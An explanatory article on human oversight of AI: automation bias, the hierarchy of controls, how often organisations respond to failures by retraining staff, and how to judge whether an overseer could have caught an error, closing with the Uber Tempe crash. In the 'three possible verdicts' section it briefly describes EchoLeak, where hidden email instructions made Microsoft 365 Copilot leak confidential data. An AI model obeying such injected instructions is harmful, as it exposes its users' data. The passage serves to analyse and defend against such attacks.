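# When fixes to AI failures place the burden on human overseers

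## Human overseers, automation bias and the hierarchy of controls

A human overseer is a person whose job is to monitor an AI system or review its outputs, and to correct or stop the system when it is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Overseers still miss errors, and the organisation then has to choose a corrective action, or fix, to prevent the failure from happening again. It can focus on the person, usually by training them again ("retraining"), or on the system and the job around it, which includes training the AI model further ("model retraining").

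A hypothetical case, adapted from a scenario in Gaube and colleagues' framework, shows the range of choices. A hospital uses software that estimates the probability of bleeding on each CT scan of the head. One night it gives a low probability to a scan with a small bleed. The radiologist, who has a long queue, sees the low score and signs the scan off as normal, and the patient goes home. Afterwards the hospital could stop using the software on emergency scans. It could buy a more accurate product, or keep this one only to decide which scans a radiologist reads first. It could have the software hide its score until the radiologist has entered a reading. It could also add a second reader, cut the number of scans per shift, send staff a reminder or send the radiologist on a course. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. It may need the developer, which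 EU law calls the provider, to make some of these changes.

Something similar has happened with older software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients were unnecessarily treated with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners as a result.

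### What overseers do

Some overseers must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Others supervise a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses the usual names for these arrangements, human-in-the-loop for approval and human-on-the-loop for supervision. In its manufacturing examples, software that predicts when machines need maintenance can run under supervision, while a decision to shut down production should wait for a person. Either kind of overseer may also have to do the task by hand when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do.

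Gaube and colleagues rank three things an organisation can ask of overseers by difficulty. The easiest is taking over, followed by detecting errors. The hardest is what they call synergy, in which the overseer overrides wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, ideally so well that person and machine do better together than either would separately. Synergy is hard because an overseer can fail either by accepting wrong output (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct output (under-reliance). A natural measure of an overseer's work is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the overseer detects and corrects. If the head-scan software makes 20 errors in a month and radiologists correct 12, the catch rate is 60%. The catch rate needs to be considered alongside the number of correct outputs overturned, because a radiologist who rejected every score would miss no errors but would make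 the software useless. An organisation seldom knows all of the AI's errors, but it can estimate the catch rate by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among the real cases.

Gaube and colleagues also warn of arrangements that leave the overseer responsible for preventing harm but without the power to prevent it.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the absence of a warning as an all-clear, despite available evidence to the contrary. The term comes from research on aviation and healthcare and predates current AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting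 on wrong automated advice, as the clinicians did when they treated patients for a heart rhythm they did not have. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as the radiologist did.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how software that warns prescribers about medication errors affected their work, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The software was conventional decision support that predates current AI. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when its alerts were correct and rose by 86.6% when it was wrong. Participants acted on false alerts, and where the software failed to give an alert, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition with no software. The control condition shows that people could find these errors unaided, and most of those they missed were serious.

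Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, typically when other tasks compete for attention. For example, after months of accurate scores, a radiologist might only glance at low-scoring scans while answering the phone. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. These conditions are not unusual in hospitals.

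Researchers disagree about whether automation bias and complacency are distinct. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) use the terms interchangeably but note that others distinguish them by their causes. The distinction is useful when choosing a fix, because more time per scan would probably help a reviewer who barely looked at the image more than one who looked, had doubts and deferred to the AI's score.

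### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the overseer's job is so hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants with some examples from the flight deck. She criticized designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators still have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

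Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concludes that monitoring for rare faults is humanly impossible and that an alarm has to do it. Somebody must then notice when the alarm is broken, but operators do not watch equipment closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Having them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down readings without taking them in.

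The computer was installed because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, yet the operator is now expected to confirm that those decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The computer takes more factors into account, and does so faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check it.

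Operators of automated systems usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average. But manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would also arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, while an operator called in by an alarm has no such preparation.

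Some of these findings apply to AI more strongly than others. The half-hour limit applies most directly to people who supervise a system running by itself. A radiologist opening one scan after another has a more active job, so the vigilance experiments are weaker evidence about it. Checking a machine that outperforms its checker is difficult in both jobs, though, and gets harder as systems improve, because errors become rarer and harder to recognise. Bainbridge thought it unreasonable to expect sustained attention to events that almost never occur, but she still saw value in training. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in it, since their operators get so little practice in ordinary work.

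### The hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls is an established method in workplace safety for deciding which fixes to consider first. It ranks safety measures, starting with removing the hazard and ending with measures that depend on people's behaviour and with protective equipment. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels, which employers are meant to work through from the top. NIOSH wrote it for physical hazards such as chemicals and machinery. The right-hand column below applies it by analogy to the head-scan software.

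| Level | Workplace examples from NIOSH | Counterpart for the head-scan software |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical | Not using AI for this decision |
| Substitution | Plant-based printing inks in place of solvent-based ones | A safer system, or a narrower role such as sorting the reading queue |
| Engineering controls | Barriers, ventilation, modified equipment | Technical limits, such as giving no score for types of scan on which nobody has tested the software |
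| Administrative controls | Training, job rotation, rest breaks, slower line speeds | Review duties, second readers, written rules, warnings, training |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators, hard hats | No settled equivalent |

The idea is older than the five-level list. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*, a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, traces it to a 1938 standard on protective equipment. The commentary on that standard used the example of granite cutting, where it said that removing the dust with an exhaust system was better than letting it fill the air and then protecting the worker from breathing it. A 1947 textbook recommended building controls into the plant and its machinery, and called respirators a last line of defence. In 1971 the federal workplace safety regulator adopted the principle in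 its first rules. For accidents rather than disease, the National Safety Council ranked four measures by preference, with training third, after eliminating the hazard and guarding against it at its source.

According to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls* (2024), an earlier version of the hierarchy began with engineering controls, but most versions now put elimination and substitution above them. One American design standard puts avoidance first, meaning a safety review at the design stage that keeps the hazard out of the workplace.

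A measure's rank depends mainly on how little it relies on anyone's behaviour. NIOSH prefers the top three levels because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a ventilation system works hour after hour without supervision. A respirator protects only a worker who has one that fits and who wears it, and an inspector who sees workers wearing theirs cannot tell whether they do so on other days. The Office also argued that a measure near the source of the hazard leaves room for a backup behind it, while a main protection at the worker leaves nothing to fall back on. This argument applies well to AI.

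Higher-ranked measures can fail too. Ventilation stops working when the fan breaks, and carbon tetrachloride, once a substitute for petroleum naphtha, turned out to be toxic. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of the hierarchy in healthcare, describes the ranking as one of "presumed" effectiveness. The ranking is therefore a starting point for a decision and does not prove that a given fix will work.

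Applying the levels to AI takes some judgement. Elimination removes the AI's errors but may bring back the human errors that the AI was there to reduce. A substitute model will make its own mistakes, perhaps in places where overseers have not learned to look. Engineering and administrative controls are easy to confuse because both can be software, but only an engineering control works when nobody is paying attention. By that test, a block on untested types of scan is an engineering control, while a warning banner on the radiologist's screen is an administrative one. Hiding the AI's score until the radiologist has entered a reading is a mixed case, because the software enforces the order of the steps but the quality of the reading still depends on the radiologist.

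Protective equipment is the level of the hierarchy that applies least well to AI. A respirator protects the person who wears it, but the person at risk from an AI system is often a patient or job applicant, who has no part in operating the system and may not know it exists.

Human oversight belongs on the fourth level because it is a duty that an organisation gives to a person, and it protects the patient only if that person carries it out well every time, even at the end of a shift. When a hospital responds to the missed bleed by retraining the radiologist, it uses one administrative control to repair another. If retraining is the only fix, the hospital still relies on the same level of control that just failed. The software makes the same errors at the same rate, and the conditions under which the radiologist overlooked one have not changed. Training is still worth including. NIOSH calls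 for workers and supervisors to be trained in the use of whatever controls an employer selects, and a course can help a radiologist who never learned where the software is weak.

### The three grades that hospitals use

Hospitals have a shorter version of the ranking for use after something has gone wrong. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' patient safety centre developed it in 2001, modelling it on the NIOSH hierarchy. *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide to investigating medical accidents, sorts fixes into stronger, intermediate and weaker actions according to how far they rely on people remembering to do the task correctly. Researchers who grade investigation reports often call the three grades strong, medium and weak. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* explains that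 strong recommendations depend less on changing what people do, medium ones adjust policy and practice, and weak ones depend on changes in behaviour.

The stronger actions in IHI's table include using tubes and fittings that staff can only connect the correct way, and removing unnecessary steps from a process. Intermediate actions include checklists, extra staff at busy times and computer alerts about drug interactions. Weaker actions include warnings, new policies and ordinary training. The sorting is not perfectly consistent, since "tangible involvement by leadership" counts as a stronger action even though it depends entirely on what people do.

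The hierarchy grades both training and checking at two levels, and these distinctions matter a good deal for AI. Demonstrating how to use difficult equipment is a weaker action, while simulation-based training with periodic refreshers and observation is an intermediate one. Having two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently is also intermediate, but having one person look over another's calculation is weaker. Most review of AI output resembles the weaker form of checking, because a person looks over a result the machine has produced. By the same analogy, a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's score comes closer to the intermediate grade.

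*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a study of investigations in mental healthcare, used a different version with three tiers, placing elimination and substitution together at the top, design controls in the middle and administrative controls at the bottom. All training falls into the lowest tier, including simulation courses that IHI would grade as intermediate. England's National Health Service has taught its patient safety specialists the full hierarchy and, according to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, described training and procedures as among the least effective actions.

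IHI asks each investigation to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, asks for one per root cause in its *guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*. Both accept weaker actions until something stronger is in place. Both also say that training is often necessary to establish proficiency but is unlikely to produce lasting improvement on its own.

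## How often the fix is to retrain people

Two studies of what happens after AI failures cover about a thousand incidents each, but neither measures how often organisations retrain people. Training is easier to count in court decisions about lawyers who filed citations invented by AI, and in the recommendations that hospitals write after accidents. Judges order training in a minority of the citation cases. In hospitals, training makes up 4% to 61% of the fixes, depending on the hospitals and on what the researchers counted.

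### AI incident databases

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI failures and controversies that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. Three researchers read the incidents and noted any responses. They then sorted the responses to 200 incidents in which someone had done more than make a statement into ten kinds of action. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, applied these categories to the whole collection using each incident's summary and linked articles. In a check of 200 incidents, its action labels matched the human coders' 87% of the time.

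In 51% of the incidents, those responsible for the harm made a public statement (an apology, justification or denial). The AI's design changed in 10.6%, and a company or other user discontinued a product or feature in 4.4%. One incident could count in several categories. The 4.4% figure is rougher than the 51% because an error rate of 13% matters more for a rare action than for a common one.

Staff retraining is not one of the ten categories. The nearest is a change of law or policy, which appears in 7.5% of incidents and covers companies' internal policies as well as new legislation. Since the researchers derived the categories from the incidents, news reports probably seldom mention retraining. Organisations may still retrain staff often, but a company has little reason to announce it, and Xiao and colleagues warn that undisclosed internal changes are hard to detect from public sources.

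Official accounts of what went wrong would help, but there are very few. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for them in the AI Incident Database, a similar collection whose editors began tagging responses from developers and deployers in 2023. Of 962 incidents, 48 had a tagged response. Most of the tagged reports described the reactions of victims, legislators and other outsiders, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. These included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and a report on a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy. The organisations promised to learn and improve, but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

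Some of the less formal replies shifted responsibility to the system's users. When a sepsis prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Xiao and colleagues describe a case in which Tesla, facing a lawsuit over a crash, published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Neither company announced retraining in these statements, but retraining is the obvious fix for an organisation that blames the user.

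Better figures would require incident reports that state what each organisation changed afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that there are no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting AI incidents, and that existing schemes collect different kinds of data. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. If a second radiologist caught the missed bleed before the patient came to harm, the hospital could retrain the first one without the case entering the statistics.

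### Court orders over invented citations

Language models sometimes invent legal cases, or cite real ones for things the court never said. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted filing is responsible for checking it, and is therefore the human overseer. If a false citation reaches the court, the lawyer's check either failed or never happened.

Damien Charlotin, a legal data researcher in Paris, maintains a public list of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it had 2,203 by October, including 1,264 from 2026. Some of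 the growth comes from older decisions that Charlotin added late. The October list had 939 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than he had found by the end of December. Even so, it had more from the first nine or ten months of 2026 than from all earlier years together.

Most of the American entries concern people representing themselves, who have no employer to retrain them. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. The monthly rate in 2026 was more than double the 2025 rate.

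Judges order training in a minority of cases. Among the 18 newest entries for lawyers on Charlotin's list in early May 2026, at least eight record a fine or an order to pay costs. Three record a course of continuing legal education, and one of those three also required new checking procedures at the firm. Four were orders to explain the error, so penalties may have followed later. In the January version of the list, one of the 21 newest entries for lawyers included a course, which brings the total to 4 out of 39, or about one in ten. This sample is small and covers only a few weeks, but a larger tally also includes many penalties. A writer in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, counted 806 cases worldwide in mid-January, with at least 186 monetary sanctions and 70 referrals to regulators. Like a course, a fine is meant to change how the lawyer behaves and leaves the software as it was.

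Judges sometimes combine training with changes to how a firm works. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and to create "clear procedures" at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). A judge in Pennsylvania told one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal aid provider and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026). One California order on Charlotin's list required a lawyer's staff to read the transcript of the discussion in court.

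Lawyers also take courses without a court ordering them to. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector* (2025) describes a California lawyer who had to explain a motion that seemed full of invented citations. He told the judge that he had attended a class on AI ethics and would soon take another. Counts of court orders leave out courses like his, so the true share of cases that lead to training is probably higher than one in ten.

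Courts and regulators have also turned to rules about checking AI output. According to Demir, California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with invented material. The state bar there has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations. American lawyers are already responsible for what they sign, so the proposals for lawyers restate more explicitly a duty that some of them were failing to carry out.

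Courts found more false citations while judges were issuing these orders, but the rise is weak evidence against training. Training one lawyer can stop only that lawyer from repeating the mistake, and much of the rise may come from people no court had dealt with before. Peter Joy, a law professor quoted in Law360's *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions*, was sure that the lawyers involved and their firms would never do it again, but we can't tell from the total number of decisions whether he was right. Lawyers may also be using AI more, and judges may have become better at spotting invented cases. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings pass without challenge, so error rates can't be compared from year to year.

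Checking citations has also become more work. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models, ending with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name. The share of false citations fell from around 25% in the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less well-known cases, which are harder to verify. Some lawyers have told courts that they did not have time to check, and a course teaching them that AI invents cases would not give them more time.

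Liu and colleagues add that courts raised their penalties after finding that lighter ones did not deter. They think sanctions react to the problem without changing its underlying conditions, and they argue for automated checking tools, free public access to legal data, and guidance for people without a lawyer.

### What hospitals recommend after accidents

Hospitals have kept much better records of their fixes. After a serious accident, a panel usually conducts a structured inquiry into why it happened, called a root cause analysis, and recommends fixes. Researchers have graded thousands of these recommendations as strong, medium or weak, and they count ordinary training as weak. The accidents are mostly things like medication errors, falls and instruments left inside patients, so the figures are a proxy for evidence about AI.

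*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) covers all 214 investigation reports on serious events over two years at Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes. Two reviewers independently classified each recommendation, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 760 recommendations, 466 were for training and education, a category that included counselling. Only six called for simulation training with refreshers, and two for an engineering control or similar device.

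*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eleven studies from six countries and sorted 4,579 recommendations from ten of them. Training was the most common type, at 27%. Strong recommendations made up 6.8% of those that fitted the three grades, or 4.9% of the total, which also included 656 that were too vague to classify. Without the Hong Kong figures, which are part of the total, training's share would drop to about 21%, assuming that the reviewers carried over the Hong Kong count unchanged. However, the vague group contains 280 entries from a Brazilian hospital that read only "provide counseling", which Kwok and colleagues would have counted as training.

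The more recent *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* covers 300 investigations of the most harmful incidents of 2022 and 2023, 100 from each of three Australian states. Some recommendations had several parts, so the researchers classified 1,314 items from 1,006 recommendations. The most common item was to review or improve an existing policy or guideline, which counts as a medium-strength fix, and training came second. A fifth of the investigations produced at least one strong recommendation, and a tenth produced only weak ones.

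Formal investigations cover the worst accidents. Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, looked at how managers at a Finnish university hospital handled 5,463 medication errors that staff reported between 2017 and 2021. The researchers graded each report by the strongest action documented in it, so the grades don't show training when a manager combined it with something stronger.

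| Study | What the researchers counted | Training | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, Hong Kong | 760 recommendations | 61% | 82% | 2% |
| Lea and colleagues, six countries | 4,579 recommendations, including ungraded ones | 27% | 46% | 5% |
| *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Australia | 1,314 items from 1,006 recommendations | 16% | 43% | 6% |
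| Valkonen and colleagues, Finland | Strongest documented action in 5,463 reports | 4% | 47% | 2% |

Strong fixes are rare in all four studies. The share for training varies about fifteenfold, and training makes up most of the fixes only in Hong Kong. Part of the variation comes from differences in what counts as training. The Finnish managers seldom arranged formal training, but in 27% of reports the strongest action was a discussion or counselling, and in another 8.5% a reminder about existing rules. Adding training and appeals to be more careful brings the total to 42%. This broader figure is a better measure of how often organisations try to correct the person, because a talk with a manager relies on the employee's behaviour as much as a course does.

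All these grades predict how well a fix will last, but the studies contain little evidence on whether the predictions came true. Lea and colleagues found minimal empirical support for the grading schemes in healthcare. None of their eleven studies gave full figures on whether incidents recurred, although one reported that similar incidents happened again after several investigations. In another, local managers rated 277 completed actions and thought that 84% had made things better or much better. The managers were judging changes in their own hospitals and may have been lenient, but hardly anyone else had checked whether the fixes worked.

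### Why investigators choose weak fixes

Investigators often stop once they find a person's mistake. In Hong Kong, 46% of the root causes concerned staff behaviour, and the usual response was to discuss the incident at a meeting, re-educate the staff involved or raise their awareness with one-off training. The most common single cause, at 30%, was a "violation" of a policy or guideline. Strictly speaking, a violation is deliberate, but Kwok and colleagues found that many reports used the word when someone had forgotten a checking step or had not been aware of the situation, and that the panels had not asked why. In the Australian sample, 32 of the 300 investigations attributed the incident only to the people involved.

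The way panels collect evidence encourages this. They rely heavily on staff interviews and documents, which readily show what individuals did. They seldom watch people do the work or simulate it, which would reveal more about the conditions in which it was done. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* compares its average of about three contributing factors per investigation with the 15 or 16 that human factors specialists have identified in aviation incidents. Hospital panels consist mostly of clinicians, who may know little about human factors, the study of how equipment, tasks and working conditions affect what people do. In Hong Kong, the hospital authority had last run central training for investigators in 2009.

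Panels that find a fault in the system may lack the authority to correct it. All of Hong Kong's public hospitals share one electronic system for patient records. Training needs only the department's agreement, but a panel that wants to change the records system has to consult people at several levels, get approval from hospital and central committees and wait for feasibility tests, which usually takes months if not years. In the meantime, colleagues may question the panel's competence, or resent a large change they think one employee's mistake does not justify. Kwok and colleagues suspect that panels choose weaker recommendations partly to avoid this process and the responsibility that comes with it.

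Several patients in Hong Kong received drugs to which they had a known allergy. Staff had typed the allergy into a free-text box, which the medication software could not check against new prescriptions. Some panels recommended converting these notes into structured entries so that the software could raise an alert. Others, reviewing incidents with the same cause, recommended training or told staff to check allergy histories more strictly.

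Strong proposals can also end in weak action or none. In the Finnish hospital, the employees who reported errors made 253 strong proposals. Only 25 of these reports ended with a strong action on record, while 98 ended with a weak one and 44 with none. Valkonen and colleagues point to limited resources and note that some proposals, such as a new patient information system for the whole healthcare system, were unrealistic. They also found comments in which managers explained how someone should have acted, or dismissed a report because no patient had been harmed.

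Investigators have their own reputations to consider and may doubt that managers will pay for anything ambitious. Some recommendations may have less to do with the accident than with a project already under way. None of the studies Lea and colleagues reviewed reported using a specific method to turn an investigation's findings into recommendations.

### Applying the hospital findings to AI

The hospital percentages are not reliable estimates for AI. Hospitals must investigate certain accidents, and researchers can read every report, while AI incident databases contain what journalists happened to cover. The failures also differ, because a nurse who gives the wrong dose has made the error, while a radiologist who signs off on a wrong score has missed an error that software made. The software error gives investigators an obvious technical cause to examine, which might lead to stronger fixes.

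The reasons for weak fixes are more likely to carry over, especially for deployers. A radiology department can book a training course within days, while a change to software it has bought usually depends on the developer. The figures from Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this. AI companies were involved in 109 of the 112 incidents that led to a design change. For end-users, the study's term for those responsible for harm through their use of AI, design changes appeared in about 0.1% of all incidents. These figures come from public reports and do not cover what end-users did instead, so they cannot show that deployers used training.

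Unlike a hospital panel, a developer can often correct a fault for many customers with one update, and may receive reports from all of them. A hospital that sees one missed bleed cannot easily tell whether the radiologist was careless or the software has trouble with a certain kind of scan. Kwok and colleagues recommend analysing similar incidents together because a panel that sees only one event has difficulty judging how vulnerable the system is. With AI, similar incidents may be spread across dozens of deployers, each of which has retrained its own staff.

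## Finding out whether the overseer could have caught the error

Before the hospital sends the radiologist for training, it should find out whether they could realistically have caught the missed bleed. Training cannot help anyone notice an error that left no visible trace. The investigation therefore starts by reconstructing the radiologist's situation that night, using only what they could have known at the time.

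### Six questions about the overseer's position

Investigators first need to know what the screen showed. The manual is a poor guide because updates change the display and hospitals choose their own settings. They should recover the display from that night and note whether the score appeared before the images and whether anything warned that the software handles this type of scan badly.

Then they look for independent evidence, meaning anything that did not come from the AI and could have contradicted it. The radiologist had the scan. Someone who reviews loan refusals may have only a score and a summary from the same AI, and can do little more than check that the two agree. Evidence counts only if the overseer could get it in their normal work. If getting an earlier scan meant phoning another hospital at night, few radiologists would have asked for it when the score was low.

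The time the overseer had depends on the job. A queue of 60 scans in four hours allows four minutes each, including the written report. Someone supervising a system that acts by itself has from the first sign of trouble until the last moment when stopping the system would help, which may be a few seconds.

Investigators should also ask what else the overseer was doing, and separate duties the employer assigned, such as answering calls from the emergency department, from things the overseer chose to do. They should count the correct outputs that came before the error, because long runs of correct outputs encourage complacency. If the software misses one bleed in 1,000 scans and a radiologist reads 50 scans a shift, a miss occurs about once every 20 shifts.

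Finally, did the overseer have the authority to stop the system or overrule it? Daily practice may differ from the rules. For example, a radiologist may be free to reject a score but know that the department questions anyone who often does so.

### Hindsight and the substitution test

People who know how a case ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was. This hindsight bias affects investigators as much as anyone. A radiologist who knows that a scan contains a bleed will probably find it, but that is weak evidence that a colleague could have found it when the scan was number 43 in the queue.

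In a presentation on just culture, an approach to accidents that seeks a balance between punishing everyone and blaming no one, the Aerospace Corporation (2026) warns against claims such as that a team could have caught a problem months earlier if it had reviewed the data. Nobody knew the outcome then, and the person making the claim is picking out details that only now look important. The team also found and fixed many other problems in the meantime. An investigation of an overseer should likewise count the errors the overseer caught.

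Safety managers in several industries use the substitution test to judge whether a comparable colleague would have done the same. The test is often part of a flowchart based on the work of the psychologist James Reason. In Vietnam Airlines' version, peers decide whether someone equally motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error in similar circumstances. If so, the person who made the error is probably blameless. If not, the airline looks for causes in the system, such as insufficient training, before it considers negligence.

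Almost any colleague *could* have made a given error, so a test phrased like the airline's is easy to pass. EPUT, a National Health Service trust in Essex, instead asks in its flowchart whether peers *would* behave in the same way, which is more useful for choosing a fix. It also asks whether the person missed training that the peers received and whether senior staff failed to provide the usual supervision. If the answer to any of these questions is yes, action against the individual alone is unlikely to be appropriate.

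The clearest reason to train one person is that they lack training their peers have had. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, treats an error by someone with less training or experience than their peers as an unintentional mistake that may show a need for more training. If nobody in the department has learned where the software is weak, the radiologist's colleagues would probably have missed the bleed too, and training only the radiologist would leave the others untrained.

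Because some errors involve a broken rule, Network Rail's *A guide to using the fair culture flowchart* puts two tests before the substitution test. One rules out deliberate harm, and the other, the foresight test, checks whether the person followed safe working practices and whether it was practicable to do so. In Reason's version, culpability depends on whether the person knowingly did something an average operator would recognise as risky. Network Rail looks at personal history last, and only if peers would probably have acted differently. Vietnam Airlines notes that repeated errors don't prove fault but may suggest a need for training or counselling. When someone overseeing AI makes repeated errors, it is worth checking first whether they get the hardest cases.

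Peers who know the outcome have the same hindsight as the investigators. A better method is to put the missed scan, with its original score, into the ordinary queues of ten colleagues who haven't heard about the incident. If seven of them miss it, most overseers would probably have missed it too. The colleagues should not know they are being tested, since people who expect a test will look harder than they do on a normal night.

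### Three possible verdicts

The answers to these questions support one of three verdicts. The first is that the overseer could not have caught the error, because there was no usable evidence, no time or no power to act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes such a case, a software flaw called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to the inbox, would then give away confidential data. Training users to check Copilot's answers would not have helped, because the attack worked without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

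The overseer may also have been able to catch the error, but under working conditions that made a miss likely. For example, the bleed may have been visible on the scan, but the radiologist had only four minutes to read it, the phone was ringing, and the AI's last several hundred scores had been correct. In that case, the fix should start with those conditions.

The remaining possible finding is that the overseer could have caught the error and most colleagues would have. The hospital should look first at the individual only in this case, and it still needs to know why this person missed the error. Training helps someone who lacks knowledge or practice, but it does little for a radiologist who was ill, or who knew the rule and ignored it.

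### The 2018 Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains enough detail to answer all six questions.

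The operator's tablet showed the car moving along its route. Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its classification of her kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

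| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, with Herzberg in the next lane |
| 1.2 | The system calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system begins a gradual slowdown |
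| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but she got no signal that it had begun. When it ended, the system still did not brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether.

The operator could check the road independently of the system by looking through the windscreen. The NTSB found that she had a clear line of sight and that the street lights were bright enough, although the car's video made the road look darker than it was. A police officer who drove the same car towards a stand-in pedestrian saw the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so that figure overstates how far away someone who did not expect a pedestrian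 would have seen one.

An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The shorter estimate starts when the car left the curve, since drivers in a bend rarely look beyond their own lane. The longer one starts closer to when the car first detected her. Either would probably have been enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator looked up about one second before impact.

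The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she looked towards where the phone lay 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She was also assigned to note unusual events on the tablet. Until autumn 2017 a second person in the car did that job, but Uber switched to a single operator, which let it put more cars on the road. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. The operator was not using the tablet before the crash, so the extra task did not distract her then, but a second person in the car might have seen Herzberg or objected to the phone.

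The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert told her that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could therefore respond to an alert, and had perhaps come to expect one. But since she had taken three seconds to respond, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been of little use. She did have the authority to intervene, because touching the brake or the steering wheel would have given her control at once.

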